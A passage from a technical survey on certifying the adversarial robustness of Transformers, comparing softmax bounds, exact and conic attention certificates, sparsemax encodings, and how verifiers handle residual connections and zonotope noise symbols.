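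Enforcing the sum helps less with plain intervals. In the earlier example, the original formula gives [0.18, 1.36] for both weights. Since the weights sum to 1 and each is at least 0.18, neither can exceed 0.82. The corrected interval, [0.18, 0.82], no longer includes impossible weights above 1, but it is still wider than the exact one.

### Curved bounds

Replacing every step with linear bounds discards information that a verifier could keep for longer. Wei and colleagues instead look for a convex lower bound, which bends upwards, and a concave upper bound, which bends downwards. Optimisation software can handle these bounds efficiently, and their tangents give linear bounds.

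Their simpler construction keeps the exponential and reciprocal steps. Let q be the denominator in the difference form, so the weight is p = 1/q, and let p_min and p_max be the ends of its exact range. The chord of the reciprocal gives

p ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max · p_min · q.

The older method would now replace the exponentials inside q with tangents. Wei and colleagues leave them unchanged, because q is convex and the minus sign makes the bound concave. For the lower bound, they replace the exponentials inside q with chords but keep the reciprocal exact.

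The other construction takes logarithms. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a well-known convex function called log-sum-exp, and the logarithm of the weight is its negative:

log p = −log(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁)).

Wei and colleagues bound p from above by writing it as exp(log p) and replacing the exponential with its chord between log p_min and log p_max. They keep log p exact because it is already concave.

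With two scores, the lower bound comes from a chord of log p instead. Taking the exponential of that chord gives

p ≥ p_min^λ · p_max^(1−λ),

where λ runs from 0 to 1 as s₂ − s₁ moves from its lowest to its highest value. With more scores, a simple chord is no longer available. The lower bound becomes exp(s₁) divided by the sum of the chords of exp(s₁), …, exp(sₙ). A shifted version first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from all of them. The exponentials are flatter there, so the chords fit better, but the differences between scores have wider ranges than the scores themselves.

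The formulas can be compared on two scores in [0, 1]. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5.

| Bounds on the first weight | Lower bound at equal scores | Upper bound at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Linear at every step | 0.353 | 0.731 |
| Curved, exponential and reciprocal | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| Curved, log-sum-exp | 0.443 | 0.556 |

The log-sum-exp bounds are about half as far from the true weight as the other curved bounds. The linear upper bound is no better than a constant here. It equals 1 when s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, where the true weight is 0.731.

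Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential–reciprocal one, and that the same holds for the lower bounds when there are two scores. With more scores, the log-sum-exp lower bound can be looser, but they found few such cases in tests on random score ranges. In those tests, the log-sum-exp construction halved the average error of the upper bound almost regardless of the number of scores. For small weights, the linear upper bound was at least ten times worse than a constant bound.

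*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) derives log-sum-exp in a different way. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also contain products and powers of noise symbols. Without a safeguard such as Shi and colleagues' cap, the estimated range of the denominator can cross zero when the scores are very uncertain, and the reciprocal step then fails. The paper avoids this by computing the weight as the logistic function of −log q′, where q′ is the denominator without its constant 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), accepts any number. Shi and colleagues and DeepT had both provided sound treatments of softmax for sets years earlier, although the paper claims that the literature had none.

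### Verified rates on MNIST and SST

Wei and colleagues gave the curved bounds directly to an optimiser to verify the confidence estimates of ensembles of image classifiers. The time per MNIST image rose from 10.9 seconds to about 92, though a specialised solver might be faster than the general-purpose one they used. For attention, they had no tight convex bounds on products, so they replaced the curves with tangent planes at the midpoint of the score ranges, which an existing linear verifier could use.

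They tested three image classifiers with self-attention on the first 500 test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. All three had been trained on deliberately altered images, a method called adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of images certified. Its "linear" column gives results for a combination of the best features of the softmax bounds from Shi and colleagues and from DeepT, so it does not measure either verifier as a whole.

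| Network (ordinary accuracy) | Largest change per pixel | Linear | Exponential–reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Shifted log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
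| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Big (99%) | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Big | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Big | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

Changing only the softmax bound more than doubled the certified share for the medium network at 5/256. Over all nine settings, the percentages correspond to 1,803 certificates out of 4,500 with the linear bounds and 2,837 with the shifted log-sum-exp bounds. The paper's text gives 2,572 for the shifted bounds, which does not match its table. The unshifted bounds certified a few images the shifted ones missed, so running both would certify slightly more images.

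The gains were much smaller on SST film reviews, where the classifier had an accuracy of 74% and the perturbation was an ℓ∞ ball in the embedding space.

| Perturbation size | Linear | Exponential–reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Shifted log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 0.08 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| 0.12 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

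The improvement over the linear bounds was at most 2.2 percentage points across all eight perturbation sizes tested. Softmax therefore cannot have been the main obstacle to certifying this text classifier, at least not in a way that these bounds could fix.

### One plane for the whole softmax

*GaLileo*, published in 2024, drops the decomposition and bounds each weight directly with a linear function of all n scores. This is meant to account for the scores' joint effect on each weight. These bounds must still hold over the whole score box, where each score varies independently within its own range.

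The weight can bend upwards, downwards or both ways as each score changes, so a direct extension of the usual rules would have to distinguish up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ for 32 words. GaLileo treats each score separately and needs only 2n cases, or 64 for the same 32 words.

The lower plane equals the weight at the corner of the score box where the weight is smallest. For each score, the verifier compares the weight's slope at this corner with its average slope along the box edge leading away from it. It uses the smaller of the two as the plane's slope in that direction. The verifier builds the upper plane in the same way from the opposite corner.

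For two scores in [0, 1], this gives

0.269 + 0.197(1 + s₁ − s₂) ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.731 − 0.197(1 − s₁ + s₂).

When the scores are equal, the bounds are 0.466 and 0.534, closer to the true weight of 0.5 than any of the curved bounds in the earlier table. They also give the exact range, [0.269, 0.731].

But the published rule is not sound for every score box. Keep s₁ in [0, 1] and let s₂ lie in [−1, 0]. The smallest weight is 0.5, at s₁ = s₂ = 0. The slope there is 0.25 in each direction, and the average slope along each edge is 0.231, so the rule gives the lower bound

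0.5 + 0.231(s₁ − s₂).

At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, this claimed lower bound is 0.962, which exceeds the true weight of 0.881. A slope of 0.190 would have given a valid bound.

The error comes from a step in the soundness proof. The weight rises as either score moves away from the corner, but less steeply once the other score has moved. The proof uses the fact that the weight always rises, which does not guarantee that it rises as steeply as along the edge. Unless the software differs from the published formulas, some of the certified radii below may be too large.

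### GaLileo's certified radii

The experiments compare *GaLileo* with CROWN-BaF, the mixed forward and backward method of Shi and colleagues. They cover models with 3, 6 and 12 layers on SST and with 3 and 6 layers on Yelp. Hidden sizes range from 128 to 512. For each model, the verifiers computed a certified radius for every word in ten correctly classified sentences of fewer than 32 words. The table shows a selection of the average ℓ2 radii and the average time per word.

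| Dataset, layers, hidden size | CROWN-BaF radius | New radius | Ratio | CROWN-BaF time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3, 128 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 1.03 | 5.9 s | 5.8 s |
| SST, 6, 128 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.34 | 15.9 s | 16.0 s |
| SST, 12, 128 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 1.27 | 53.8 s | 52.5 s |
| Yelp, 3, 128 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 1.32 | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Yelp, 6, 128 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 1.45 | 26.8 s | 22.2 s |
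| Yelp, 6, 512 | 0.0074 | 0.014 | 1.89 | 31.3 s | 28.6 s |

The paper's headline figure is a radius up to 3.24 times as large as the baseline's. The largest average gain in its tables is 2.91, for the six-layer Yelp model with hidden size 512 under the ℓ1 norm. Most gains are far smaller, and on three-layer SST models they never exceed 9%. Running times are about the same as the baseline's.

Even with a better softmax bound, the certified radius shrinks sharply with depth. On SST with hidden size 128, it is about 70 times smaller with 12 layers than with 3. Perturbing more words also reduces it. For the three-layer SST model, the ℓ2 radius falls from 0.149 to 0.047 when the adversary can perturb the five most vulnerable words instead of the two most vulnerable.

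Vision Transformers trained on MNIST have even smaller radii. The average ℓ∞ radius is 0.00068 with two layers and 0.0000098 with four. Wei and colleagues certified most images at 0.016 for all three of their networks. The networks differ in several ways, but adversarial training may account for much of the gap.

The paper also combines its softmax planes with zonotopes and compares the result with DeepT on Yelp models with hidden size 128. The radii are again for the ℓ2 norm.

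| Layers | DeepT radius | Combined method's radius | DeepT time | Combined method's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.194 | 0.216 | 24.1 s | 12.0 s |
| 6 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 48.4 s | 26.7 s |
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 112.4 s | 50.9 s |

The combined method is about twice as fast, but it certifies a smaller radius with six layers. The two softmax planes must be made parallel before a zonotope can use them, and this can remove the advantage.

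The Yelp models in both tables appear from their description to be the same. If they are, DeepT's radius for the six-layer model is about 11 times the radius from the new linear planes, and the choice between zonotopes and linear bounds matters much more than the softmax rule. This gap would also support the explanation suggested earlier for DeepT's 28-fold gain, that the mixed method's forward pass loses a lot of precision in deep networks.

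### What later work uses as a baseline

Researchers still usually compare verifiers with the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues, as they did in the 2026 tests of BuFFeT and of interpolated planes. Beating that method doesn't show that a verifier also beats the softmax bounds from 2023 and 2024.

In the BuFFeT experiment, a tighter softmax bound improved the margin bound by roughly 1%. This is at least consistent with the small gains that Wei and colleagues found on SST and that *GaLileo* reports for three-layer SST models.

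There is also no theoretical ranking of the bounds. Ataei classifies bounds by how quickly their error shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller. For attention, the error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation's size. Ataei writes that nobody has established the rate for the linear and zonotope verifiers of Transformers.

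## Weighting the values: bounding softmax together with what follows

A head uses its attention weights only to average the value vectors. The linear and zonotope verifiers described so far fix bounds on the weights before taking into account the values that the weights multiply.

### Bounding weights and values separately

Suppose a row has three scores whose exponentials each lie in [1, 2]. Each weight then lies between 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. If the three values are 0, 1 and 4, multiplying each weight's range by its value and adding the results gives [1, 2.5], while the true range of the weighted average is [1.2, 2.25].

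The error looks small only because the values are small. Since the weights sum to 1, adding 100 to every value should simply raise the average by 100.

| Method | Values 0, 1, 4 | Values 100, 101, 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for the weights | [1, 2.5] | [61, 152.5] |
| Separate ranges, weights sum to 1 | [1.1, 2.3] | [101.1, 102.3] |
| Exact | [1.2, 2.25] | [101.2, 102.25] |

An average of 100, 101 and 104 can't be 61. Linear bounds and zonotopes have a milder form of the same problem. A large value magnifies the approximation error in its weight, as in the earlier example with values 10 and 11.

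Forcing the weights to sum to 1 removes most of the error, but not all. The bound of 1.1 comes from the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which no scores in the box can produce. The first weight reaches 0.5 only when the other two exponentials are both 1, which makes the other weights 0.25 each.

### Why the minimum lies at a corner

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, skip the separate bounds on the weights and minimise the average itself. Let K be the number of scores in the row, and let c_j be the amount that position j would contribute to the margin if it received all the attention. With y_j = exp(s_j), the problem is to minimise

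c·softmax(s) = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

over the score box, where each y_j varies independently between a lower end L_j and an upper end U_j.

Hold every exponential fixed except y_i. The average then has the form

(c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D),

where A and D collect the fixed terms. Its derivative is (c_i D − A)/(y_i + D)². The numerator does not contain y_i, so the average either rises over the whole range of y_i, falls over the whole range, or stays constant. In every case one of the two ends is at least as good as any point between them. Starting from any minimum and moving the exponentials to their ends one at a time, the verifier arrives at a corner of the box with the same value.

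A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 candidates for the minimum. For 32 words, that is 33 corners instead of about 4.3 billion. More weight on a position lowers the average if that position's coefficient is below the average, and raises it if the coefficient is above. At the minimum, positions whose coefficients are below the minimum average therefore have their scores at the upper end, and positions whose coefficients are above it have their scores at the lower end. (If a coefficient equals the minimum average, its score can be at either end.) Once the coefficients are in ascending order, the only unknown is where the scores switch from upper to lower ends, and there are K + 1 possible places.

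In the example, c = (0, 1, 4) is already sorted, and the four candidates are as follows.

| Scores at the upper end | Exponentials | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| First and second | 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.2. The coefficients below it, 0 and 1, have large exponentials, while the coefficient above it, 4, has a small one. Running totals of the numerators and denominators let the verifier evaluate all the candidates in one sweep. The sort therefore takes most of the time, and total work grows as K log K.

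The earlier softmax bounds choose planes or curves for each weight without knowing c. To measure the difference this makes, Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran 600 synthetic trials at each of six row lengths from 4 to 128 scores. They measured the gap between each lower bound and the smallest margin that an attack could find. The exact minimum reduced the gap left by the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues by 13% with 4 scores and 20% with 128. It reduced the gap left by their own reimplementation of GaLileo's planes, which they tested on up to 16 scores, by only 3% to 6%. Most of the gap therefore remained even with the softmax solved exactly, though some of it may exist because the attack missed smaller margins.

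### From one row to the margin

To use this inside a verifier, Rezazadeh and Davoodi carry a linear lower bound on the margin backward to the attention output. Multiplying the bound's coefficients by the output matrix W_O and then by the value vector of position j gives c_j. If the values are uncertain, the verifier uses a lower bound on each c_j, which is sound because the attention weights are never negative. It solves the minimization for every row of every head and adds the minima to a lower bound on the rest of the expression. Rezazadeh and Davoodi call the method Vertex-CROWN, after CROWN, the standard backward linear method that supplies the other bounds.

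They tested it on small image classifiers with patch embeddings, attention and a linear classifier, but no feed-forward network. The adversary could change every pixel, with brightness measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The binary task was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| MNIST task | Largest change per pixel | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
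| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0 | 97.2 |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The largest gains come at radii where the scores are too uncertain for the linear softmax bounds to work well, but most images can still be certified. With ten digits, the verifier has to prove nine inequalities per image instead of one, and both methods certify far less.

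The other main experiment used a full block, with a residual connection and a feed-forward network after the attention. Here Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran both CROWN and Vertex-CROWN and kept the higher bound for each rival class. This is sound because both methods give lower bounds on the same margin.

| Dataset and hidden size | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | CROWN | Higher of the two |
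|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 0.01 | 70.8 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 0.02 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 0.03 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16 | 0.02 | 67.2 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, 32 | 0.005 | 34.6 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, 32 | 0.01 | 34.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The percentages in the two tables have different denominators. The MNIST experiments included only images that the network classified correctly before any change. The full-block experiments included every image and counted misclassified ones as uncertified, so no method could score above the ordinary accuracy. In the second row, the network classified 358 of the 500 test images correctly, and the number certified rose from 28 to 70, or from 7.8% to 19.6% of the 358.

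Even after this correction, the gain is 12 percentage points, compared with 57 for binary MNIST at 0.03, partly because the number of classes differs. Ten-digit MNIST at 0.02 is a closer comparison, where both experiments counted only correctly classified images. The gain was about 10 points for attention alone and about 4 points for a full block (from 10.2% to 14.3%). The two networks also differed in accuracy, so the block may not explain the whole difference.

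A full block adds sources of error outside the softmax. The verifier must replace the feed-forward network's ReLUs with lines before computing c, and even an exact minimum gives a loose bound if c is wrong. It also minimises the residual path separately from the attention output, although both depend on the same pixels. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured such errors separately on tiny networks. In one with a ReLU after the attention, relaxing the ReLU caused the whole remaining gap of 0.625. In another, with a single attention row, loose bounds on the values caused 0.157 of a gap of 0.205. In a third, with two rows and a residual connection, treating the scores as independent caused 0.228 of a gap of 0.379, and minimising the rows separately caused the rest.

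Ordinary CROWN is often better at small radii. On the larger Fashion-MNIST model, adding Vertex-CROWN raised the bound for 31% of the correctly classified images at radius 0.01 and for 99.7% at 0.02. α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, also compared better at the smaller radius. On a residual attention block, it certified 41.0% of images at radius 0.03, while Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%. At 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN 16.3%.

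Solving the softmax exactly takes almost no time. On an MNIST block, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone, and the sort and sweep accounted for an estimated 0.0002 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went into bounding the scores, the values and the rest of the network.

### The best bound from score intervals, and its limits

Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can return a higher lower bound if it knows only c and the interval of each score. Some softmax input within those intervals attains the exact minimum, so a higher bound would be wrong for that input.

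But a verifier usually has more information about the scores than their intervals. In an earlier example, two scores both equalled 0.5 + 0.5ε, so each weight was always 0.5. If the values are 0 and 1, the head's output is exactly 0.5. Vertex-Softmax receives only the interval [0, 1] for each score and returns a lower bound of 0.27. DeepT's difference form would give exactly 0.5.

Scores can also depend on the values they weight. Consider two positions. The first has score t and value 1 − t, where t is one coordinate of its embedding and lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The second has a fixed score and value of 0. The head's output is

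w(t) · (1 − t), with w(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The product of the weight and the value has a minimum of 0.311, at t = 0.5, where the value is lowest but the weight is highest. A method that uses only the ranges has to multiply the lowest value, 0.5, by the lowest weight, 0.378, which gives a lower bound of 0.189.

Ataei uses a similar example to show that such methods can't avoid the loss. If the score and the value came from two different coordinates of the embedding, the ranges would be the same, but the adversary could actually reach 0.189. A sound method of this kind has to cover both cases, so it can't do better than 0.189 in either.

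The problem remains when perturbations are small. If t lies in [−0.05, 0.05], the true minimum is 0.487 and the separate bound is 0.463. The error of 0.024 is nearly as large as the output's whole range, 0.025.

### Keeping weights and values together

Ataei's conic certification keeps track of the link between a position's weight and its value. It bounds the output of one attention head along a chosen direction using a conic program, which maximises a linear function over a convex set built from certain standard shapes and can be solved efficiently. The head's output is not linear because it contains products of variables, such as wt in the example's w(1 − t) = w − wt. The method therefore introduces a new variable p for wt, and variables W and T for the squares w² and t².

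Without any constraints, p could take any value. The method arranges the variables in a matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite, a condition that the matrix of every real input satisfies. Among other things, this implies

(p − wt)² ≤ (W − w²)(T − t²).

Two more constraints limit the right-hand side. If t lies in [−r, r], then T is at most r². If w lies between w_lo and w_hi, then

W − w² ≤ (w − w_lo)(w_hi − w).

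Together they keep p within r(w_hi − w_lo)/2 of the true product. Both r and w_hi − w_lo shrink with the perturbation, so this error shrinks with the square of the perturbation. For t in [−0.05, 0.05] it is at most 0.0006, compared with 0.024 from separate ranges.

The method represents the softmax through the logarithm of each weight, which equals the score minus the log-sum-exp of the row. The exponential cone, a standard convex set, expresses exactly the condition that the weight is at least the exponential of its logarithm. The method bounds the weight from above with a chord of the exponential, whose error also shrinks with the square of the perturbation. This error affects the bound only at positions whose values can exceed the head's output, because extra attention on a low value would reduce the quantity that the program is maximising.

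Ataei also gives a certificate that needs much less computation. It uses the ranges of the weights, the fact that the weights sum to 1, and a limit on their total change. For the values 0, 1 and 4 it gives a lower bound of 1.1, which is looser than Vertex-Softmax in this case. Once the ranges are known, a greedy algorithm computes the certificate for a million positions in 1.4 seconds.

When the query is fixed, Ataei can compare both certificates with the exact answer. The output can exceed a number λ exactly when the sum of exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) over positions j can be positive, where h_j is the value of position j along the chosen direction. Each term depends on only one token, so an algorithm can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest λ the output can reach.

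### Conic certificates on GPT-2

The tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 entries per token. Each head attended to five tokens, and the query could vary. Ataei perturbed every normalised token that a head reads by up to a set fraction of the token's length. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeded the worst output found, as a percentage of the output's range of movement.

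| Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy certificate | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.2% | 18.6 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5% | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

CROWN and α-CROWN used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues here, so this is a stronger baseline than the 2020 method. The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases, half of them with the query fixed. CROWN's error was much larger throughout, though it also shrank roughly with the square of the perturbation, which no theorem guarantees. Tuning α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed the typical ratio between the errors by less than 0.1%, which suggests that better slopes can't close the gap.

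The conic program is much slower than CROWN, which took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head. On four processor threads, the conic program took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens, 115 with nine and 382 with thirteen. At the thirteen-token rate, bounding all 144 heads for one query position and one direction would take about 15 hours if the heads ran one after another. The matrix gains about 193 rows and columns with each token. Ataei proposes a sparser version that grows more slowly and keeps the theoretical guarantee, but does not measure its accuracy.

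These results also don't certify any label. The perturbation starts at the input of each head instead of at the word embeddings, and the method doesn't carry the bounds from one layer to the next. Ataei lists certification through several layers as future work. The GPT-2 tests do show how much precision a verifier loses inside one head when it handles the scores, the softmax and the values one operation at a time.

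### Replacing the softmax with sparsemax

Another option is to change the network so that the softmax no longer needs approximation. Martins and Astudillo introduced a replacement called sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It returns the point closest to the score vector among all vectors of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The result has the form

p_i = max(s_i − τ, 0),

with the threshold τ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.2, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. It never gives a weight of exactly zero.

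Sparsemax is piecewise linear, like the ReLU. For two scores, the first weight is ½ + ½(s₁ − s₂), cut off at 0 and 1. This makes sparsemax easy to describe exactly, but not less sensitive than softmax. If both scores range over [0, 1], the sparsemax weight can be anything from 0 to 1, whereas the softmax weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to encode a whole Transformer as an optimisation problem. The solver looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whose size is the largest radius any verifier could certify. Binary variables encode the sorted order of the scores, which scores exceed the threshold and which ReLUs are active. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain, and enter as quadratic constraints. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also points out that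 these products remain, and removes the first kind with "program heads", in which a fixed program determines where to attend from the tokens and their positions. The attention pattern is then constant for a given prompt, so the head's output is linear in the values.

Liao and colleagues tested their encoding on a system that warns drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. Each input had ten time steps with 14 features each. The Transformer had one layer, two heads with four entries each and layer normalisation without the division, and the networks in the study had only about 1,600 neurons. Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy noticeably. The one-layer model predicted the direction correctly in 98.31% of cases with sparsemax and 97.95% with softmax. With two layers, the figures were 98.52% and 98.61%, respectively.

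Even at this size, the exact search was slow. In the timing tests, the adversary could change only the last time step, and the problem still had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. The solver averaged 2,367 seconds over five test inputs, and some runs hit the one-hour limit without a final answer. By comparison, the 32-token layer counted earlier has 524,288 attention products.

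Two additions cut the average to 223 seconds. The first computes the range of each sparsemax weight from the corners of the score box, as in the difference form of softmax, so the solver can rule out many cases in advance. The second searches outward from the original input in steps, so it finds a nearby adversarial input before the solver has to consider the whole perturbation set. If time runs out, the region already searched still gives a valid certified radius.

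In return, the results reflect the robustness of the network itself rather than the quality of a bound. Liao and colleagues compared the Transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size on 60 inputs. The Transformer had the larger radius on 26 inputs and the smaller one on 32, with two ties. They then trained five networks of each kind and checked 20 inputs per network at a radius of 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust on all 100 inputs, and the Transformers on 69. For the other 31, the solver found a perturbation that changed the prediction, whereas an incomplete verifier could have failed on them because its bounds on attention were loose.

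## Residual connections and the cost of tracking dependence

Each encoder layer of the original Transformer contains two residual connections. One adds the attention block's input to its output, and the other does the same for the feed-forward network. Addition is affine, so neither needs an approximation. But both terms of each sum depend on the same input, and a verifier that does not track this dependence computes a range that is too wide.

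If x is a number in [−1, 1] and a sub-layer computes f(x) = −0.9x, the sum x + f(x) is 0.1x, so its true range is [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic adds [−1, 1] and [−0.9, 0.9] and gets [−1.9, 1.9], which is 19 times as wide. The sum could reach 1.9 only if x were 1 on the residual path and −1 inside the sub-layer.

The error compounds with depth. Six layers have 12 residual additions. If every sub-layer computed −0.9x, the output would shrink to 10⁻¹² times the input, but the interval bound would grow to about ±2,200.

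Adding the intervals of the two residual branches loses no precision when the branches move in the same direction. For example, if f(x) = 0.9x and x lies in [−1, 1], the interval [−1.9, 1.9] for x + f(x) is exact. If the sub-layer multiplies a vector by a single matrix W and the vector's entries vary independently, the addition loses precision only where W has a negative number on its diagonal, because each output entry depends on the matching input entry only through the diagonal. Real sub-layers apply several matrices with nonlinear functions in between, so the addition can lose precision in more cases.

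### Keeping the two branches linked

A zonotope tracks the dependence between the two branches through their shared noise symbols. With x = ε₁, the sub-layer returns −0.9ε₁, and adding the coefficients gives 0.1ε₁. The verifier stores the coefficients in a matrix with one column per symbol and adds the two branches column by column. The sub-layer usually creates new symbols for its approximations, so the verifier fills those columns with zeros for the residual branch.

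Backward propagation, which starts at the margin and works towards the input, preserves the dependence between x and f(x) by adding coefficients. Suppose the verifier reaches z = x + f(x) with a coefficient of 1. The addition passes this coefficient to both branches. The residual branch contributes 1 to the coefficient of x and the sub-layer contributes −0.9, for a total of 0.1. The verifier has to add both contributions before it continues past x.

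For this to work, the bounds on a quantity must be able to refer to more than the layer directly before it. The original CROWN code handled only plain feed-forward networks, according to a comparison in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. That paper's own software accepts general network structures without manual conversion of the model. DeepPoly, a verifier whose algorithm is equivalent to CROWN's, orders all the neurons in a network and lets the bounds on each neuron use any earlier neuron. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) extends DeepPoly to vision Transformers that read text in photographs.

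The table compares the methods on three residual additions. The first is the example above. The second subtracts ReLU(x) from x, with x in [−1, 3]. The third computes y − 0.9y, where y = ReLU(t) is the output of an earlier layer and t is in [−1, 3]. The linear bounds use the smallest-area lines from the first section, and the zonotope uses its own ReLU rule.

| Method | x − 0.9x | x − ReLU(x) | y − 0.9y |
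|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 0.3] |
| Intervals | [−1.9, 1.9] | [−4, 3] | [−2.7, 3] |
| Zonotope | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−1, 0.75] | [−0.075, 0.3] |
| Linear, forward | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0.9] |
| Linear, backward | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−1, 0] | [−0.1, 0.3] |

Forward bounds lose nothing in the first two cases because x is the input. In the third, y already has a gap between its lower and upper functions, and the forward method counts this gap once for each branch. This happens throughout a deep Transformer, since the input of every layer after the first carries approximation errors. Better ranges for the nonlinear operations don't solve the problem. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* gives a worked example where backward bounds were tighter than forward ones even when the backward pass reused the relaxations from the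 forward pass.

Shao and colleagues say that DeepPoly-style linear bounds are more precise than zonotopes. The second column is consistent with this, but in the third the zonotope has the slightly better lower bound, so the ranking can depend on the operation.

### How noise symbols accumulate

Nearly every approximation adds a new symbol to the zonotope, and a residual connection keeps all the old ones. The 32-token layer counted earlier has 256 entries per token, four heads and 16,384 ReLUs. If every position is uncertain and DeepT computes softmax from score differences, this layer can create the following symbols.

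| Source | New symbols |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | 4,096 |
| Exponentials in the softmax | 126,976 |
| Reciprocals in the softmax | 4,096 |
| Weighted values | 8,192 |
| ReLUs whose range crosses zero | up to 16,384 |
| Total | up to 159,744 |

Most of these symbols are unnecessary. In the difference form, each exponential enters the denominator of only one weight, so its error symbol affects nothing else. The verifier can replace all the symbols that belong to a single weight with one symbol whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. This describes exactly the same set and leaves 4,096 symbols for the whole softmax and 32,768 for the layer.

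No such shortcut exists for the rest, because the output matrix W_O and the feed-forward weights spread each symbol over many entries. After six layers there could be 196,608 symbols. Each of the layer's 8,192 output entries has a coefficient for every symbol, so there are 1.6 billion coefficients, which take about 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing time can grow even faster than memory, because DeepT's precise rule for dot products involves every pair of symbols, and six times as many symbols make 36 times as many pairs.

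DeepT therefore has to reduce the number of symbols as it moves through the network. Its running times are consistent with a limit on that number. In the comparison on Yelp models described earlier, it took 24.1 seconds with three layers and 112.4 seconds with twelve, so four times the depth took only 4.7 times as long. If the number of symbols had kept growing, each layer would have taken longer than the one before.

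### Merging the smallest symbols

*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* gives a reduction rule called DecorrelateMin_k. The rule sums the absolute values of each symbol's coefficients across all quantities, keeps the k symbols with the largest totals, and removes the others. Each quantity then receives one independent error term, as large as the sum of the absolute values of its removed coefficients.

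Consider two quantities with three symbols:

x₁ = 1 + 2ε₁ + 0.3ε₂ − 0.1ε₃,

x₂ = 2 − ε₁ + 0.3ε₂ + 0.2ε₃.

The totals are 3 for ε₁, 0.6 for ε₂ and 0.3 for ε₃. With k = 1, the rule keeps ε₁ and returns

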